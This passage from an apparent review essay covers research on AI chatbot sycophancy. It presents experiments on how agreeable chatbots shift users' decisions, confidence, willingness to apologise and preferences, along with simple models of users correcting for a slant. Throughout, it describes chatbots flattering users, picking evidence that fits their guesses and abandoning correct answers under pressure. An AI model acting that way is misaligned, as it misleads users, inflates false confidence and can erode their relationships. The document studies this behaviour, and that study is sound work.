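The same method can track a model through training. Murthy and colleagues trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two sets of ratings, one from people and one generated by AI with an emphasis on truthfulness and following instructions. The human ratings led to more weight on kindness and less on information. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, but differences between the original models persisted and seemed to matter more than the choice of ratings. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which training multiplies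 the probabilities that the original model gave to its answers. However, each run made only one pass through the ratings, and longer training might have increased their influence.

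## Experiments with people: how users respond to agreeable advice

A slanted answer misleads users only if they fail to allow for the slant, and a company gains from flattery only if users like it. Researchers have tested both points on several thousand people. Compared with having no chatbot, using an ordinary, mildly sycophantic one moved people's decisions away from their first leanings. Agreeable chatbots left people surer of themselves than open criticism or unbiased evidence did, and in one experiment less likely to find the right answer. People liked agreement better than criticism, but making an ordinary chatbot even more agreeable did not make them like it more.

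### Opposite leanings moved closer together

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann asked about 1,500 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. The researchers designed the *baseline* chatbot to resemble ChatGPT and told the *more sycophantic* one to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Each participant made three or four decisions alone and three or four with each chatbot.

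The chat began with a standard message to the chatbot that stated the participant's leaning and so indicated which answer would please her. A language model later checked every conversation against a list of 201 arguments. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points.

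If chatbots reinforced people's leanings, participants who leaned in opposite directions would end up further apart after a chat than without one. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average choices, in standard deviations.

| | No chatbot | Baseline | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning users | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

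The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving towards the middle by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot neither narrowed nor widened the gap significantly compared with deciding alone, so the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit.

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by an at least marginally significant amount in ten of the 30 tasks and widened it in one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Chance alone would produce one or two such widenings in 30 tasks. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a right answer and tasks without one.

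Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and most expected the opposite of what the experiment found. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart, and only 10 per cent predicted convergence as strong as the experiment found. Sycophancy came up in the survey before the experts made these predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

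The result also doesn't depend on an unusually restrained chatbot. The researchers sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the other chatbot. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. This comparison covers only first replies, so newer models could still differ in how readily they give in during a long conversation.

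In tasks with a right answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so convergence was useful there. It isn't necessarily an improvement in questions of taste, because two people who want different things may have good reason to choose differently. Participants became more confident in these choices too, but that doesn't mean they chose better.

The share of supporting arguments in the chatbot's replies predicted people's choices better than ratings of how much it agreed with or flattered them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This supports distinguishing sycophantic content from a flattering tone. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts, but was unrelated to how long people talked. The researchers did not vary facts and arguments separately, so these patterns are only correlations.

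### Subtracting the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a short model of a user who expects some sycophancy. The AI has evidence s about the best answer. It dislikes misreporting this evidence but also likes to lean towards the user. If d is +1 for a user who leans up and −1 for one who leans down, the AI chooses its message m to maximise

−(m − s)² + 2βdm

For a user who leans up, raising the message m slightly adds 2β per unit to the AI's payoff and subtracts 2(m − s). These are equal at m = s + β, which is the best message. For a user who leans down, the best message is s − β. The AI therefore reports its evidence s plus a fixed slant of β towards the user's leaning.

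The user doesn't know β exactly but knows its average across AI systems, β̄. She corrects the message by subtracting β̄ from it if she leans up, or adding β̄ if she leans down. She then takes a weighted average of her own view and the corrected message. If w is the weight on the corrected message and G is the original gap between two users with opposite leanings, advice changes the gap by

w × [2(β − β̄) − G]

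The 2 appears because the slant moves the two users in opposite directions. If the users expect exactly this slant, the first term disappears and the gap shrinks by wG, as it would with an impartial AI.

Suppose two people are planning similar shops. One expects 100 customers a day and the other expects 40, while the AI's evidence points to 70 for both. Each gives equal weight to her own estimate and the corrected message.

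| Actual slant | Slant they expect | What the AI tells them | Their final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 100 and 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 and 70 | 85 and 55 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 and 60 | 85 and 55 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 90 and 50 | 90 and 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 and 60 | 90 and 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 110 and 30 | 100 and 40 | 60 |

A slant of 10 does no harm if both owners expect it, but an unexpected one keeps them further apart. Variation in the slant also makes the AI's messages less reliable, so owners should give them less weight. Suppose an owner's own view has a variance of 400, the AI's evidence has a variance of 300, and the slant has a variance of 100 across AI systems. She should give the corrected message a weight of 400/800, or one half. If she knew the slant exactly, the weight would rise to 400/700, or 0.57.

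Here, users can correct for the AI's exaggeration by subtracting it, because the AI's payoff depends on the message it sends and not on what the user does after reading it. Such a payoff resembles a habit learned in training, which doesn't change when one user becomes more sceptical. Subtraction doesn't work in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender responds to the receiver's discount by exaggerating more.

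Users can correct for an assistant's inflated praise only if different evidence produces different messages. Suppose an assistant marks business plans from 1 to 10 and always adds 3 to the mark a plan deserves, up to a maximum of 10. A user who knows this can work out that a plan marked 7 deserves a 4. But plans that deserve 7, 8, 9 or 10 all get a 10, so she can't tell them apart. If the assistant added 9, every plan would get a 10, and she couldn't tell any of them apart. The same is true if the assistant calls every plan "promising".

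The conversations in the experiment carried much more information than a single mark. Even in the baseline chatbot's slanted replies, 38 per cent of the arguments were opposing ones, and the mix varied. A user accustomed to 62 per cent supporting arguments could reasonably read an even split as a warning.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that people subtract the slant. In the table, owners who expect no slant also move closer together when the actual slant is 10. If these owners had equal and opposite leanings, they would move apart only if the slant exceeded 30, because the AI would then give them figures more extreme than their own. Convergence could therefore mean either that people correct for sycophancy or that ordinary sycophancy is too weak to outweigh the information in the advice.

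Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as the model predicts if experience teaches people to expect the slant. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would also increase convergence. Asking people beforehand how one-sided they expected the chatbot to be would help separate the two explanations.

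### When the chatbot chooses the examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths studied a task in which the chatbot controlled all the evidence. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed sequences of three numbers and that 2-4-6 followed it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot. They guessed three times in all.

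Many people facing 2-4-6 guess a rule narrower than the true one, such as numbers that go up by two. 8-10-12 fits both rules, but 2-8-14 fits only the true one. The researchers told some chatbots to give sequences that fitted the participant's guess and others to give ones that contradicted it. A third group of participants received random even numbers regardless of their guesses. The *default* chatbot ran the game without instructions on how to pick sequences.

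| How the chatbot picked sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −57 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −21 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +10 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5 |

People with the default chatbot found the rule one-fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet they became more confident. Confidence fell sharply in the random group, which was mostly appropriate because seven in ten of them still hadn't found the rule. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. With about 100 people in each group, the difference between this rate and the default group's could easily be due to chance.

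A calculation shows how a true example can mislead a rational person. Suppose all the numbers are between 2 and 20, and a participant thinks two rules equally likely: any three even numbers, or three even numbers that go up by two. There are 1,000 sequences of the first kind and eight of the second. If she assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that follow the rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, and seeing it makes her 99 per cent sure of that rule. If the chatbot actually picks only sequences that fit her guess, the narrow rule, then 8-10-12 is equally likely under both rules and should not change her mind.

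Batista and Griffiths prove that in their model, a chatbot that draws its examples from the rule each user states leaves users' average belief unchanged, even as each user becomes more certain. Suppose every user starts 60 per cent sure of the narrow rule and 40 per cent sure of the broad one, and states each rule with that probability. About six in ten will then see examples of the narrow rule, and the rest will see examples of the broad one. With enough examples, users become nearly certain of the rule they stated, but the group's average belief in the narrow rule is still about 60 per cent, no closer to the truth than before.

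The experiment supports the warning about biased evidence more firmly than the claim that sycophancy caused the bias. The default chatbot may have produced sequences like 8-10-12 because they resembled 2-4-6, regardless of what the participant had guessed. Researchers could check this by hiding the guesses from the chatbot. Participants also couldn't propose their own sequences, whereas users in ordinary conversations can ask for examples that would prove them wrong.

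### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions far more often than people did. The models also sided with the author on 51 per cent of Reddit posts where the community had judged the author to be in the wrong.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect of such answers. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

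People who discussed a real conflict with an affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who used a critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. Of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent contained an apology or admission of fault after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after affirming ones.

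In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply influenced their judgement just as much. To correct for an adviser's slant, a user has to know how it slants its answers, not just that it is an AI. Participants who thought the adviser was objective reacted more strongly to affirmation, as the theory predicts for people who expect no slant.

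The community's verdict is a rough standard for who was right in the imagined conflicts, but the real conflicts have no such standard. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded them to accept blame they didn't deserve. The third experiment therefore shows that the chatbots influenced how people judged themselves, but not which chatbot left them with the more accurate view.

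### Better than nothing, worse than impartial advice

The experiments seem to conflict mainly because they compare sycophantic advice with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Baseline chatbot with no chatbot | Opposite-leaning choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot with baseline | Choices were 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
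| Batista and Griffiths | Default chatbot with random examples | 6% rather than 30% found the rule |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming chatbot with critical chatbot | People rated themselves about 25% more in the right |

The example of the two shop owners shows how all these results can be true together. If the AI slants its answers by 10 and the owners expect no slant, their estimates end up 40 apart, compared with 60 without advice and 30 with an impartial AI. Only the first row of the table compares using a chatbot with not using one. In the other three rows, making the chatbot more agreeable, or its evidence more favourable to the user's view, had the effect that critics of sycophancy fear.

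The chatbots also differed in how much they could add to what people knew. A chatbot that helps with a tax estimate can explain how tax brackets work, which is useful even with some flattery. A chatbot asked about a quarrel gets most of its evidence from the user, who gives only one side. In the number game, sequences chosen to fit a guess contained almost nothing that could correct it. Sycophancy should do the most harm where the chatbot has little independent information to offset the slant.

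Another likely reason is how strongly people held their views. Participants in the 30 tasks had usually formed their leaning a minute earlier and had little reason to defend it, while those who described a real conflict were judging their own conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to reinforce views tied to people's identity. The results from three-minute chats also don't rule out the simulated spirals, which took up to 100 rounds.

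Part of the effect on personal conflicts probably comes from comparing the affirming chatbot with a critical one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often read its answers as implicit approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were just as willing to consider that person's perspective. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because these questions differ from asking people how far they themselves were in the right. But they suggest that the critical chatbot may have changed people's minds at least as much as the affirming one did.

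An experiment would settle much of this if it gave people with real conflicts either no chatbot, an ordinary one, a neutral one or a critical one. It would need to record what participants thought before the conversation and, ideally, what the other person in the conflict thought.

### Whether people want agreement

The theories of training and competition depend on whether users reward accuracy or agreement. Here, too, the results depend on the comparison.

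Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the affirming model more, and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Some described it as objective or honest even though it had only repeated their own view. Such users reward agreement because they mistake it for accuracy, and might stop if they learned that the model affirms other users too.

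Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared a chatbot with ordinary sycophancy to a more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later task, a marginally significant difference. These effects are tiny, but they give a company no reason to add flattery. The underlying model mattered more, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to stay with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o.

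In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4 mini four sets of instructions and tested how often it still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Rated respect | Rated satisfaction | Rated trust |
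|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Ordinary | 60% | – | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 4.47 | – | – |

The objective version was the most accurate under pressure, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Yet the strongly sycophantic version, which almost always gave in, was not rated significantly better than the ordinary one.

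The results don't show that these people preferred false answers, because their conversations were about matters of opinion and the accuracy figures come from a separate test with no human users. The objective version also had instructions to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. Researchers could test this with a version that disagreed just as often but more warmly.

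The objective version affected people's confidence, which fell in 14 per cent of conversations with that version, compared with 4 per cent with the ordinary one. Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails. A company that ranked these versions by user ratings would reject the objective one without learning whether it had helped people less.

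Together, these experiments suggest that approval rises as a chatbot moves from criticism to mild agreement, then levels off at about how agreeable ordinary chatbots already are. If so, companies have a reason not to make their chatbots blunter, but little reason to make them more sycophantic. The experiments used different models and questions, so this pattern is still a guess. Averages could also hide differences between users, with some wanting much more praise and others less.

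The curve may look different when people want personal advice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without being told which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

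A large minority, 45.4 per cent, therefore preferred the neutral or challenging AI. In the example with accuracy-seekers and praise-seekers, an assistant that can't tell users apart is honest only if at least half of them are accuracy-seekers. Even if everyone in this minority counted as an accuracy-seeker, their share would be just below that minimum. The comparison is loose, because someone who likes talking to a sycophantic AI won't necessarily punish an honest answer.

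Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations that risked undermining users' own judgement were rated more favourably than conversations overall. These ratings are closer than an experimental questionnaire to the feedback that companies can train on. But people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more independent answer.

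### Users who see through the flattery

Many users have noticed that chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people described the problem in 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users skipped the compliments and read only the substance of an answer. Others asked neutral questions, which hide the user's view from the assistant. For example, they asked about the benefits and drawbacks of a food rather than whether it had made them ill.

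One person who was using ChatGPT to plan a startup deliberately gave it weak ideas, and it supported them all. In the theory's terms, this is an easy way to learn the assistant's rule. To judge how much to trust praise for her business plan, a user could submit several plans that she knows to be bad and count how many the assistant praises, without having to start a business. The test works best if the bad plans look as serious as her own, since an assistant might reject an absurd plan and still praise a subtly flawed one.

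Learning the rule can also be painful. Another user had been certain that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, but lost all motivation and abandoned the project after realising how freely ChatGPT gave praise. The praise had never been good evidence of success, but it wasn't evidence of failure either. Someone who discovers that an assistant praises everything should return to what she believed before she asked.

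Some people want affirmation and know they are getting it. Noshin and colleagues found users who valued it while dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and some compared it to the acceptance a therapist offers. By a rough count of words, about 10 per cent of the discussions contained positive feelings about sycophancy and about 9 per cent contained serious concern. The researchers searched for posts related to sycophancy, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

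An agreeable message has value in itself to someone who wants comfort, even if it gives her no information. Standard cheap-talk models leave this out because their messages affect the receiver only by changing what she believes and does. Knowing that the message is slanted toward agreement protects her from overestimating her plan, but may not protect her from effects that don't depend on false beliefs.

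Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of such effects in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their assigned AI every other day. Users of the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, but they felt better understood, increasingly so over time. They became almost as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people.
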